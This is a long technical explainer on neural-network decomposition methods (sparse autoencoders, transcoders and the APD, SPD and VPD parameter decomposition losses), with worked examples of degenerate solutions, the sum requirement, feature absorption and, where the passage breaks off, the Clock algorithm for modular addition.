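# How to tell real mechanisms from degenerate solutions when decomposing neural networks

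## What decomposition methods do and how they can fit without explaining

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results, and repeats these steps with further matrices. One such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The intermediate lists are the network's activations, and a neuron is a single entry in a list that has just come out of the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, or parameters, until the outputs are good, but it doesn't produce a description of the resulting algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that algorithm from the trained network. As a first step, decomposition methods split the network's activations or parameters into many simpler parts, in the hope that each part is a mechanism.

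A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that does one job and that a researcher can study largely on its own. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but removing them should not change the output on unrelated inputs. If a network used all its weights on every input, there would be no separate parts to find. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) assumes that typical networks don't do this, and gives two ordinary reasons why weights go unused. The activations may be perpendicular to the directions that the weights read, or a ReLU may set the result to zero. A footnote adds that one must first accept, philosophically, that networks larger than toy models have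 such mechanisms.

### Five features in two dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons are often a poor choice of parts for a decomposition. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features are always active, the network keeps the two most important ones, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When the features are equally important and each is active on only 5% of inputs, the network keeps all five, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

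Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, while all other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by about −0.81. With arrows of length 1 and a single active feature, the network's readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes the false readings, called interference, and leaves 0.69 for the true feature. Making the arrows somewhat longer and adjusting the bias to match raises that to 1. The scheme fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together, because both then read zero and the feature whose arrow lies between them reads 0.31. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more independent features coincide on only about 2% of inputs, which is a small loss in exchange for storing three more features.

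The natural parts of this network are the five directions. Each of its two coordinates is a mixture of them, and a method has to find the directions without being told how many there are.

Researchers disagree about how much large networks rely on superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If they are right, the neurons already form a reasonable decomposition, and a learned one has to improve on them to be worth the effort.

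### Four families of method

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

The d_j are the dictionary entries, each a direction in activation space. The z_j are amounts, nearly all of them zero, which a small encoder computes from x. One learned unit, with its entry and its amount, is a latent, and the average number of latents active on an input is the L0. Training minimises a squared error plus a sparsity penalty:

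‖x − Σ_j z_j d_j‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The constant λ sets how much error the method accepts in exchange for a sparser sum. Some variants drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, 80 to 320 of them active at a time, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Researchers hope that the d_j line up with the network's own features, but no term in the loss refers to those features.

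A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so that it can stand in for the layer. The layer is usually an MLP layer, a block of neurons. Language models alternate these with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks that he and others underrated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and in his view a readable description that fits is valid. But a transcoder describes how a layer gets from input to output, and that description can be wrong even if it fits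 the data.

In the cross-layer transcoders of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), each latent reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for a layer therefore sums contributions from all the latents up to that point. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy ones. Cross-layer transcoders also give shorter explanations. In one comparison, the average path from input to output took 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another example, the per-layer version showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn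 that the shorter account has a different causal structure from the network's.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components. Each component is a vector of the same shape as the weights, and the components sum to the weights. Braun and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters. To save memory, the latter build components from subcomponents, each a rank-one part of a single weight matrix that reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance on every input, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the computation needs it. Several training losses push for few important subcomponents and an unchanged output. The 24 matrices they decomposed yielded about 10,000 subcomponents that were actually used, of which 205 on average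 were active at each position in the text. Because the subcomponents are parts of the real weights, any combination of them is a network that the original architecture could have implemented, which a transcoder doesn't guarantee.

### A perfect score from a lookup table

Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 different activations and gives an SAE a dictionary of 1,000 entries. The SAE can store each activation as its own entry. To rebuild activation number 417, it sets the 417th amount to 1 and all the others to 0. The error is 0 and the L0 is 1, and no dictionary can do better on either measure.

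The sparsity penalty does not rule out a lookup table with one entry per activation. SAE training often fixes every entry at length 1, so the table reconstructs each activation using a single amount equal to that activation's length. By the triangle inequality, the amounts in any exact reconstruction must add up to at least that length, so no exact solution has a smaller penalty than the table. A simple encoder can also implement the table if the activations all have the same length. Each activation then overlaps more with itself than with any other, and a threshold set just high enough lets exactly one latent fire.

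Yet the table explains nothing about the network, because it identifies each stored activation only by its index. For a new activation, it can at best return the nearest stored one. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) compares such solutions to a nearest-neighbour method and points out that minimising L0 pushes towards ever larger dictionaries until L0 reaches 1.

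In practice, SAEs are too small to store every training example in its own entry. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens, far more than its 73,728 entries could store one by one. But SAEs and transcoders can still learn part of such a lookup table. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all to the same test error. The SAEs of middling width learned pen strokes that many digits share, while the widest and sparsest learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. Olah trained a transcoder on a network that only computes absolute values, and repeated one input so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder devoted a latent to that input, even though the network treats it like any other.

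One repair is to count the bits an explanation takes up. Ayonrinde and colleagues bound the number of bits needed to describe one activation by L0 × (B + log₂ D), where L0 is the number of active latents, B is the precision of each amount in bits and D is the size of the dictionary. An ordinary SAE for the language model GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits for each amount, needs about 1,400 bits per token. Sending the raw activations takes 5,376. For a table with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the formula gives about 2,000 bits (they print 13,993, having multiplied the two terms in the bracket), which is more than the ordinary SAE needs. But the 1,000-entry table needs only 17 bits by the same formula, about 10 to pick the entry and 7 for its amount. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. This omission matters little when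 the data far outnumber the entries, but here the dictionary accounts for nearly all the bits.

### Four degenerate solutions

A degenerate solution is a decomposition that scores well on its loss but captures nothing about how the network computes. Four kinds appear repeatedly in the literature.

- A copy of the whole network: one part contains everything and is active on every input, so the output is perfect and the L0 is 1. Bushnaq and colleagues demand that components be simple because otherwise one could declare the network "one big parameter component" and stop there.
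- A lookup table: each training input gets a part of its own, made up to produce the right output on that input alone. Bushnaq and colleagues construct one for parameter decomposition, with a leftover component that makes the sum equal the real weights, and they never need to look inside the network to do it.
- Endless splitting: a larger dictionary replaces a general part with several narrower ones, each of which fires on a tidy set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve.
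- Good reconstruction from wrong directions: the dictionary rebuilds the activations fairly well out of directions that the network does not use. On artificial data with 3,200 known directions, one of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained reached an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and closely matched 3 of the 3,200.

Splitting is the hardest of these to call a fault, because a narrower part sometimes marks a real distinction. But splitting can lower L0 even when there is no such distinction. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each present on half of all inputs. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L0 of 1. A dictionary with three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, has the same error but an L0 of 0.75, because at most one latent is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the reduction in L0 equals the probability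 that A and B occur together, so a method that minimises L0 will split them if they ever do. In feature absorption, a related fault, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because more specific latents activate instead.

Wrong directions also weaken Olah's reassurance about SAEs. A dictionary can fit the activations and still fail to show which features they contain.

Researchers can identify a wrong direction only if they know the right ones. The ground truth of a test case is the set of mechanisms or features that researchers know, or believe, to be present in it. Planted structure is ground truth that the experimenter built into the network or the data. Korznikov and colleagues planted structure in artificial data by drawing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and switching on about 20 at a time. They could then measure recovery, the share of true features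 that some learned part matches closely. They counted a match when the cosine similarity exceeded 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of less than 37 degrees. The pentagon is a less direct case, because Elhage and colleagues chose the five features but training determined their arrangement. Nobody has the ground truth for a full language model, so researchers have to establish a criterion's credibility on cases where the ground truth is known.

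Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. All four degenerate solutions pass a test that requires both good reconstruction and a low L0. Testing on held-out inputs rules out the lookup table, because its entries don't match new inputs, but the copy of the network still passes, and so can a split dictionary or one with the wrong directions.

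## Which degenerate solutions each training loss rules out

Besides good reconstruction and a low L0, parameter decomposition requires that the components sum to the network's weights and that each one be simple. Researchers have published three versions of the method since January 2025, each with its own training loss. A loss fails to rule out a degenerate solution if all of its terms are small for that solution, so one can compare the versions by calculating these terms for each degenerate solution.

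### The losses of APD, SPD and VPD

The vector θ contains all the network's weights, f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x, and D is a measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the squared error.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the version that Braun and colleagues tested on toy networks, learns C components P₁, …, P_C, each as long as θ. Its loss has three terms:

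- Faithfulness: ‖θ − Σ_c P_c‖²
- Minimality: D( f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)) )
- Simplicity: Σ_c Σ_m |λ_{c,m}|^p over the active components, with p between 0 and 1

The faithfulness term is zero when the components sum exactly to the weights. For the minimality term, APD first estimates how much each component contributes to the output. The gradient of an output gives the rate at which it changes as each weight changes, so the dot product of the gradient with P_c approximates the effect of removing P_c. The root mean square of these products over the d outputs is the component's attribution:

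A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o (∇f_o(x; θ) · P_c)² )

APD then adds up the k components with the largest attributions to get κ(x) and runs the network with κ(x) in place of θ. Different computations can give the same output, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues also match some hidden activations.

The simplicity term approximates a matrix's rank, which is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A matrix of rank r has r non-zero singular values λ, which measure the sizes of r perpendicular pieces. When p is close to 0, each non-zero singular value adds about 1 to the sum, whatever its size, so the sum is about r.

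APD has two practical drawbacks. The user must guess k in advance, and each component takes up as much memory as the network itself. To avoid both, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents, written u_c v_cᵀ for a reading direction v_c and a writing direction u_c. In their method, SPD, small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance g_c on the current input. During training, a mask multiplies each subcomponent:

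m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

Here r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.95 means that the output should survive a reduction of up to 5%. The masked matrix is W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, and the loss has these terms:

- Faithfulness: the mean squared difference between W and Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ
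- Stochastic reconstruction: D( f(x; W), f(x; W′) ), once with random masks in every matrix and once with masks in a single matrix at a time
- Importance: Σ_c g_c^p

SPD has no simplicity term, because every subcomponent already has rank one. Researchers can later group subcomponents that are regularly important together into larger components.

VPD is the adversarial version that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model in 2026. It keeps SPD's kinds of term and adds two:

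- Adversarial reconstruction: the largest value of D( f(x; W), f(x; W′) ) that gradient ascent on the numbers r_c can find
- Frequency: Σ_c (n_c / N) log₂(1 + n_c)

N is the number of text positions in a batch, and n_c is roughly the number of positions at which subcomponent c is important. VPD also treats the leftover Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ as one more component, so the components sum exactly to W from the start. The leftover has importance 0 by definition, and a penalty on its squared size replaces SPD's faithfulness term.

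The table shows how four degenerate solutions score when the components sum exactly to the weights.

| Degenerate solution | Error with all unimportant parts off | Error with any subset of them on | Important parts per input | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component equals the whole network | 0 | 0 | 1 | Full rank on every input |
| Every importance is 1 | 0 | 0 | All of them | Rank one, highest possible frequency |
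| One made-up component per input | 0 | Large | 1 | Low rank possible, lowest possible frequency |
| Two mechanisms in one rank-one matrix | 0 | 0 | No more than in the true decomposition | Rank one, higher frequency than when separate |

### One component that copies the network

One degenerate solution in APD has P₁ = θ and every other component equal to zero. The components then sum exactly to θ. Because the other components have no attribution, APD selects only P₁ on every input where the weights matter. P₁ reproduces the network's output exactly, and no decomposition can use fewer than one component. Only the simplicity term is large, because it includes every matrix in the network whenever P₁ is active.

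How large it has to be follows from a count of bits that Braun and colleagues use to justify their loss. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits. They allow a further α bits for each rank-one piece that the component contains, which gives a total for each input of

Σ_c (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c))

over the active components. The pentagon network makes a convenient test. Its weight matrix has rank two, and each of its five features is active on 5% of inputs. At least one feature is active on about 22.6% of inputs, and on those the copy takes log₂ 5 + 2α bits, for an average of 0.53 + 0.45α over all inputs. Five rank-one components, one for each feature, take 0.58 + 0.25α on average. The copy is therefore the shorter description only if α is below about 0.27.

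Braun and colleagues note that at α = 0, all components would merge and APD would return the network's own weight vector. As α grows, merging becomes less advantageous, until every component has rank one. But a network may contain a step that really does act on many dimensions at once, and a very large α would wrongly break it up.

SPD and VPD exclude the copy by construction, since a rank-one subcomponent can't equal a matrix of higher rank. In VPD, however, the leftover Δ could still hold a copy. If every subcomponent is zero, then Δ = W, the sum is exact, and the importance and frequency terms are both zero. The reconstruction terms penalise this solution. Δ has importance 0, so the output has to be preserved when Δ is removed, but removing it here leaves a network with no weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise the size of Δ, because Δ can have high rank and training never brings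 the reconstruction terms all the way to zero.

### Calling every part important

If the predicted importance of every subcomponent is 1 on every input, the random number r_c drops out of the mask formula, so all masks equal 1 and W′ = W. Stochastic reconstruction is then perfect, and so is adversarial reconstruction, because gradient ascent has nothing to vary. Any way of splitting the weights would score equally well, including one with a separate subcomponent for each weight.

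In SPD only the importance term is large for this solution, which is why Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey include it. VPD's decomposition of a language model has 38,912 subcomponents available, so the importance term would be 38,912 at every position, compared with an L0 of 205 in the trained decomposition. VPD's frequency term would also be at its maximum, since a batch holds 32,768 positions and log₂(1 + n_c) would therefore be 15 for every subcomponent.

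The importance term on its own would push every importance to 0. Reconstruction prevents this, because with every importance at 0 the masks could switch off the entire network. If there were no noise between batches, arithmetic were exact and inactive mechanisms had no effect at all, any positive weight on the importance term would make the desired decomposition the best one. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the user has to tune the weight.

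Penalising importance also removes one incentive for endless splitting. Suppose p = 2 and an SAE reconstructs an activation from one latent with amount 1, for a penalty of 1. Two identical latents with amounts of 0.5 give the same reconstruction for a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so splitting lowers the penalty. But if a necessary subcomponent is split into two halves, removing either half changes the output, so both have importance 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2. SPD can therefore use values of p above 1, which would reward splitting in an SAE. VPD starts training at p = 2, where optimisation is easier, and steadily lowers p to 0.4, where the penalty is closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

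### A made-up component for each input

The lookup table is harder to exclude. Each component invented for a training input has importance 1 on that input and 0 on all others, and the leftover component that corrects the sum has importance 0 everywhere.

A network with two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. Let the weights be (1, 1), so that the network adds its two inputs, and let the training data be a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The correct output is 1 in both cases. A component that works on a needs a first weight of 1, but its second weight can be anything, and for b it is the other way round. One possible table is:

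- P_a = (1, 7), important only on a
- P_b = (−3, 1), important only on b
- P_rest = (3, −7), never important

The three sum to (1, 1). On input a, the output is the sum of the first weights of whatever is switched on. P_a alone gives 1, which is correct, and so do all three together. But P_a and P_b give −2, and P_a and P_rest give 4. With masks r_b and r_rest on the two unimportant components, the output is

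1 − 3r_b + 3r_rest

which is correct only if the two masks are equal. The table therefore passes when one removes the unimportant parts all together, and in this linear network it passes even when one shrinks them all by the same fraction. It fails when they can vary independently. The true components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have no such problem. On input a the second one contributes nothing, so its mask makes no difference.

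The any-subset requirement is that the output must stay the same whichever unimportant parts remain on, wholly or partly. In the example, random masks produce an average squared error of about 4.8 over the two inputs. The worst setting leaves P_rest fully on and removes the unimportant member of the other pair, which gives outputs of 4 and −6 and an average squared error of 29. Giving all three components importance 1 on both inputs would fix the reconstruction, but the table would then need three parts per input, where the true decomposition needs one.

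Only VPD's reconstruction terms penalise a lookup table of made-up components. Such components can have low rank. If each of N components is important at just one of N positions, the frequency term is N × (1/N) × log₂ 2 = 1, the lowest value possible with one important component per position, so this term favours the lookup table.

Braun and colleagues had already stated the any-subset requirement for APD. Their counterexample used a set of expert networks, each good at one task and unrelated to the original network, plus a leftover component. Checking every subset would take too long, so APD relies on attributions. On input a, the attributions of P_a, P_b and P_rest are 1, 3 and 3. With k = 1, APD would select one of the wrong components and output −3 or 3, which would reveal the fault. But these attributions use gradients, which give the exact effect of removing a component only because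 this network is linear. In a deep network, the gradient gives a first-order approximation that can be far off. For example, when an attention layer puts nearly all its weight on one position, the gradient through that choice is close to zero even if the choice matters a great deal.

The any-subset requirement also has a practical purpose. Researchers usually explain a network one input at a time and hope to combine the explanations. Combining P_a and P_b gives the weights (−2, 8), which are wrong on both inputs. If a decomposition meets the requirement, the parts that explain a and the parts that explain b can all be on together, and the output stays correct on both inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as the way to get from explanations of single inputs to an account of the whole network.

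#### Average masks and worst-case masks

The requirement should hold for every mask, but SPD tests it only on average. Suppose 200 supposedly unimportant subcomponents affect an output, half raising it by 0.01 and half lowering it by 0.01. With all of them on, or all off, the total effect is zero. Independent random masks typically produce an error of about 0.04, but a mask that keeps only those that raise the output produces an error of 1. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that they added an adversarial term because training without it gave decompositions for which a search could find masks with worse-than-random reconstruction.

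However, a search with enough freedom to choose masks would also reject decompositions that seem correct. In theoretical models of superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output, which is harmless because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. A search that can choose masks separately for each input could keep only the positive contributions, as in the example with 200 subcomponents, and make circuits look important when the network hardly uses them.

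VPD's evaluation therefore applies one set of r_c to every input in a batch. Random noise has a different pattern on each input, so a shared setting can't exploit much of it. A shared setting can still expose a systematic fault. In the two-weight example, leaving P_rest on and the other unimportant component off spoils both outputs at once. For training, Bushnaq and colleagues use a scheme that needs less compute, which carries the r_c over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch.

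They have not settled how much robustness to demand. They suggest considering which ablations a researcher would realistically make, and on which data, and requiring that those ablations preserve the output. The decomposition they trained holds up somewhat under a short search for bad masks but fails under a long one.

### Two mechanisms in one rank-one matrix

SPD assumes that a rank-one matrix is simple enough. But in VPD's language model, some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed strongly along the subcomponent's reading direction and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way.

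For a clean example, Bushnaq and colleagues turn to a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21 and uses one circuit at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to. If eight circuits write to the same direction u and read from v₁ to v₈, their sum is

u v₁ᵀ + … + u v₈ᵀ = u (v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ

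which is again a rank-one matrix. Eight subcomponents can therefore replace all 64. They sum to the same weights and give the same output, and exactly one of them is important at a time, as before. The importance term is equal in the two cases, so SPD's loss gives no reason to prefer the 64 circuits.

The frequency term is higher when a group's eight circuits are merged into one subcomponent than when they are kept separate. Suppose each circuit is important at 100 positions in a batch. If the circuits are separate, they have 800 important positions in total, and each position adds log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 to the frequency term before division by N. A merged subcomponent is important at the same 800 positions, but each adds log₂ 801 ≈ 9.6. In general, merging eight equally common circuits adds about log₂ 8 = 3 per important position.

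The logarithm can be justified by the precision needed to store the weights. Storing a subcomponent's weights with b bits gives a rounding error proportional to 2^(−b). This error affects the output only where the subcomponent is important, so the total output error grows with n_c. To keep the total below a fixed limit, b has to grow in proportion to log₂ n_c, so frequently used subcomponents take more bits to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this form largely by trial and error.

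The frequency term doesn't guarantee the right split. The suggested starting point is to give it half the weight of the importance term. Suppose two mechanisms fit into one rank-one matrix and each is used at 100 positions. With that ratio, merging them gives a lower penalty if they are used together at more than about 18 positions, because the merged version counts as one important part at those positions instead of two.

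The opposite mistake, splitting one mechanism into several, is also possible. Suppose a network has one general rank-one mechanism, and its inputs fall into eight groups whose activations lie in perpendicular directions. Reading the equation above from right to left splits the mechanism into eight narrower ones. Each can be turned off on inputs from the other groups without changing the output, so the split meets the any-subset requirement, and the frequency term rewards it. Whether the result is eight circuits or one circuit cut into eight is partly a matter of definition.

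Bushnaq and colleagues describe rank and frequency as proxies for simplicity and have "no reason to believe that they are the optimal choice". They would like to minimise the length of the description of the computation, including what happens at the nonlinear functions, but the loss measures only the description of the weights in use. They expect that rank may also fail to measure complexity in ways nobody has noticed yet. Braun and colleagues had already pointed out one such failure in APD. The same computation can have a higher total rank when a network spreads it over two layers than when it carries it out in one, so the penalty depends on the network's architecture as well as its algorithm.

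### Why the identity matrix is one mechanism

The sum requirement has a consequence that surprises people who are used to SAEs. Consider the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes a two-dimensional activation on unchanged, and suppose the activations hold three features in superposition, along directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. An SAE with three latents could represent them well. It is natural to look for three mechanisms to match, v₁v₁ᵀ, v₂v₂ᵀ and v₃v₃ᵀ, each of which passes on its own feature at full strength. But these add up to too much:

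v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ = 1.5 × the identity

Multiplying each piece by 2/3 corrects the sum. Now let the input be v₁. Its overlap with each of the other directions is −0.5, so the three pieces return:

- (2/3) v₁ from the piece for v₁
- −(1/3) v₂ from the piece for v₂
- −(1/3) v₃ from the piece for v₃

Since v₂ + v₃ = −v₁, the pieces for v₂ and v₃ together supply (1/3) v₁, and the feature's own piece supplies the other two thirds. Removing both the v₂ and v₃ pieces shortens the output by a third. Removing just the piece for v₂ shortens it by about 12% and turns it by 19 degrees. Removing any of the three pieces changes the output, so all three are important whenever any one feature is active.

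One could instead keep the three pieces at full strength and add a leftover of −0.5 times the identity. On input v₁, the leftover cancels the combined contribution of the pieces for v₂ and v₃. The lookup table relies on the same kind of cancellation, and this decomposition fails for the same reason, because with only v₁v₁ᵀ and the leftover switched on, the output is half as long as it should be.

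Two rank-one pieces along any pair of perpendicular directions also sum to the identity, so no input requires more than two important parts. For most inputs both are important, and grouping them saves the bits needed to specify the second one. The identity therefore counts as one mechanism of rank two, however many features pass through it. Braun and colleagues make the same argument for any linear map in d dimensions, where APD's loss favours a single d-dimensional component. A transcoder's latents don't have to sum to the original map, so a transcoder could keep replacing the map with more and narrower latents. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix into toy networks, SPD found only as many subcomponents as the matrix's rank.

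Grouping the pieces after training leaves a small mismatch. During training, the masks can shrink the two pieces by different amounts, but a single rank-two component would have only one mask. The test is therefore somewhat stricter than the final decomposition requires, and nobody knows yet whether this matters in practice.

### The dispute over the sum requirement

Several interpretability researchers, including one who helped to develop APD, doubt that the sum requirement suits realistic networks. They argue that if a layer applies a matrix to many features in superposition, the method will tend to return the matrix whole, as it does with the identity matrix. They say it finds separate parts only when the features are independent directions in a large enough space, where they are easy to separate anyway. A toy network with 100 features, a 1,000-dimensional input and 50 neurons seems to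 support this. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per feature, but returned the matrix leading out of them as a single block of rank 50. The critics wanted to see the second matrix split, since that is where 100 results have to pass through 50 neurons.

They also worry more generally about neurons with several inputs. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 0.6 when both inputs are 0.8, and 0 when only one of them is and the other is 0. The output is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from each input. If networks contain many neurons like this, removing the weights of one mechanism will shift the threshold for another, and the weights may not be a sum of separable mechanisms.

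The developers reply that a decomposition should leave a matrix whole if it only applies one linear map to every input, because the network is doing only one thing with it. They also think applying a single map is the best way for a network to use the matrix leading out of its neurons, since reading out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise. APD had split the same toy matrix into about 100 parts, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey consider a mistake caused by a poor choice of k.

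The situation changes when a nonlinear function follows the matrix. In the pentagon network, a bias and a ReLU follow the rank-two matrix that reads the five features back out, and they remove the interference. So when one feature is active, the rows for the other four can be turned fully or partly off without changing the output. The matrix has five mechanisms, more than its rank, and they sum exactly to its weights. The critics accept this example but find it too easy, because every weight belongs to exactly one mechanism.

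Braun and colleagues also distinguish features from mechanisms. A two-dimensional space could hold 100 million feature directions, but a 2 × 2 matrix contains only four numbers, and describing it as 100 million mechanisms would take far more information than it holds. They think the number of components can't greatly exceed the number of weights. They add that existing theoretical designs for computing in superposition build the network's weights as a sum of circuits, apart from some noise. Still, they treat this additive structure as an assumption, which they call parameter linearity, and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in networks larger than toy models.

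A weaker requirement would be that for every subset of the mechanisms, some set of weights runs just that subset. Those weights would not have to result from simple subtraction. This requirement would still rule out splitting the identity matrix into millions of parts, because no change to four numbers can remove one part and leave all the others intact. It would also allow mechanisms to share weights in more complicated ways, but none of the three methods implements it.

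VPD's language model offers some evidence on the critics' main point. Its 24 decomposed matrices could each have a rank of up to 768, so if the method had returned them whole, each would need hundreds of important subcomponents at every position. The decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues trained needs only eight or nine per matrix on average, though it makes the model's predictions somewhat worse. The sum requirement therefore still left the method a lot to find. But the totals don't show that VPD can find more mechanisms in a matrix than the matrix has dimensions, because it used about 10,000 subcomponents, fewer than the matrices' maximum combined rank of 18,432.

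## Why a perfect score can still leave the mechanism undetermined

### Feature absorption

An SAE's loss can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one, even when both reconstruct every activation exactly. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" along a direction f₁ and "is the word *short*" along a perpendicular direction f₂, both of length 1. Suppose also that the first feature is active on 30% of inputs and the second on 10%. The second is never active without the first, because "short" starts with S.

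A dictionary with one latent for each feature has an expected L0 of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Now change both latents:

- The first still writes f₁, but it is active only when the specific feature is absent, which is on 20% of inputs.
- The second writes f₁ + f₂, and it is active on the 10% of inputs that have both features.

The expected L0 falls to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the reconstruction is still perfect. An ordinary encoder can do this if the first latent reads along f₁ − f₂, which gives 1 for an activation of f₁ and 0 for f₁ + f₂. That latent then looks like a detector for "starts with S" but stays off for "short". Unlike splitting, absorption needs no extra latents, so limiting the dictionary size doesn't prevent it.

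Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name and also worked out what happens part of the way. Let the second latent write f₂ + δf₁ and the first read along f₁ − δf₂, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The expected sum of the amounts, which the usual sparsity penalty measures, is then

0.1 × (2 − δ) + 0.2

This falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.3, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. L0 stays at 0.4 until δ reaches 1, because until then the first latent is still slightly active when both features are present. The formula allows dictionary entries longer than 1. If training fixes their length at 1, the value at full absorption is about 0.34, still below 0.4.

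Trained SAEs may not reach the minimum of their loss, so the calculation shows which solution the loss favors, but not how much absorption to expect. In a toy test by Chanin and colleagues with four perpendicular features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at about two thirds of its usual strength.

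Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the model's activations, and compared it with the latents of published SAEs for that model. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. Its dictionary entry pointed about a fifth as much in the probe's direction as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from its entry, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

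To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but all the main latents for that letter miss. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it misses words for which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active. The metric also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

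These 2024 experiments used small models, but the test is still in use. *Tree SAE* (2026) adopts the first-letter set-up and adds a measure that needs no labels, the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the most similar other direction in the dictionary. In the example above, the cosine similarity is 0 for the correct pair of latents and 0.71 for the absorbed pair. A high value suggests absorption but doesn't prove it, because a network's true features may also point in similar directions.

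### Clock and Pizza

An account of how a network computes is hard to check from its answers alone, because two networks can give the same answers and compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks learned to answer all 59² = 3,481 possible questions correctly, using at least two different algorithms.

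In both algorithms the network places each number t on a circle, at an angle wt, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The Clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

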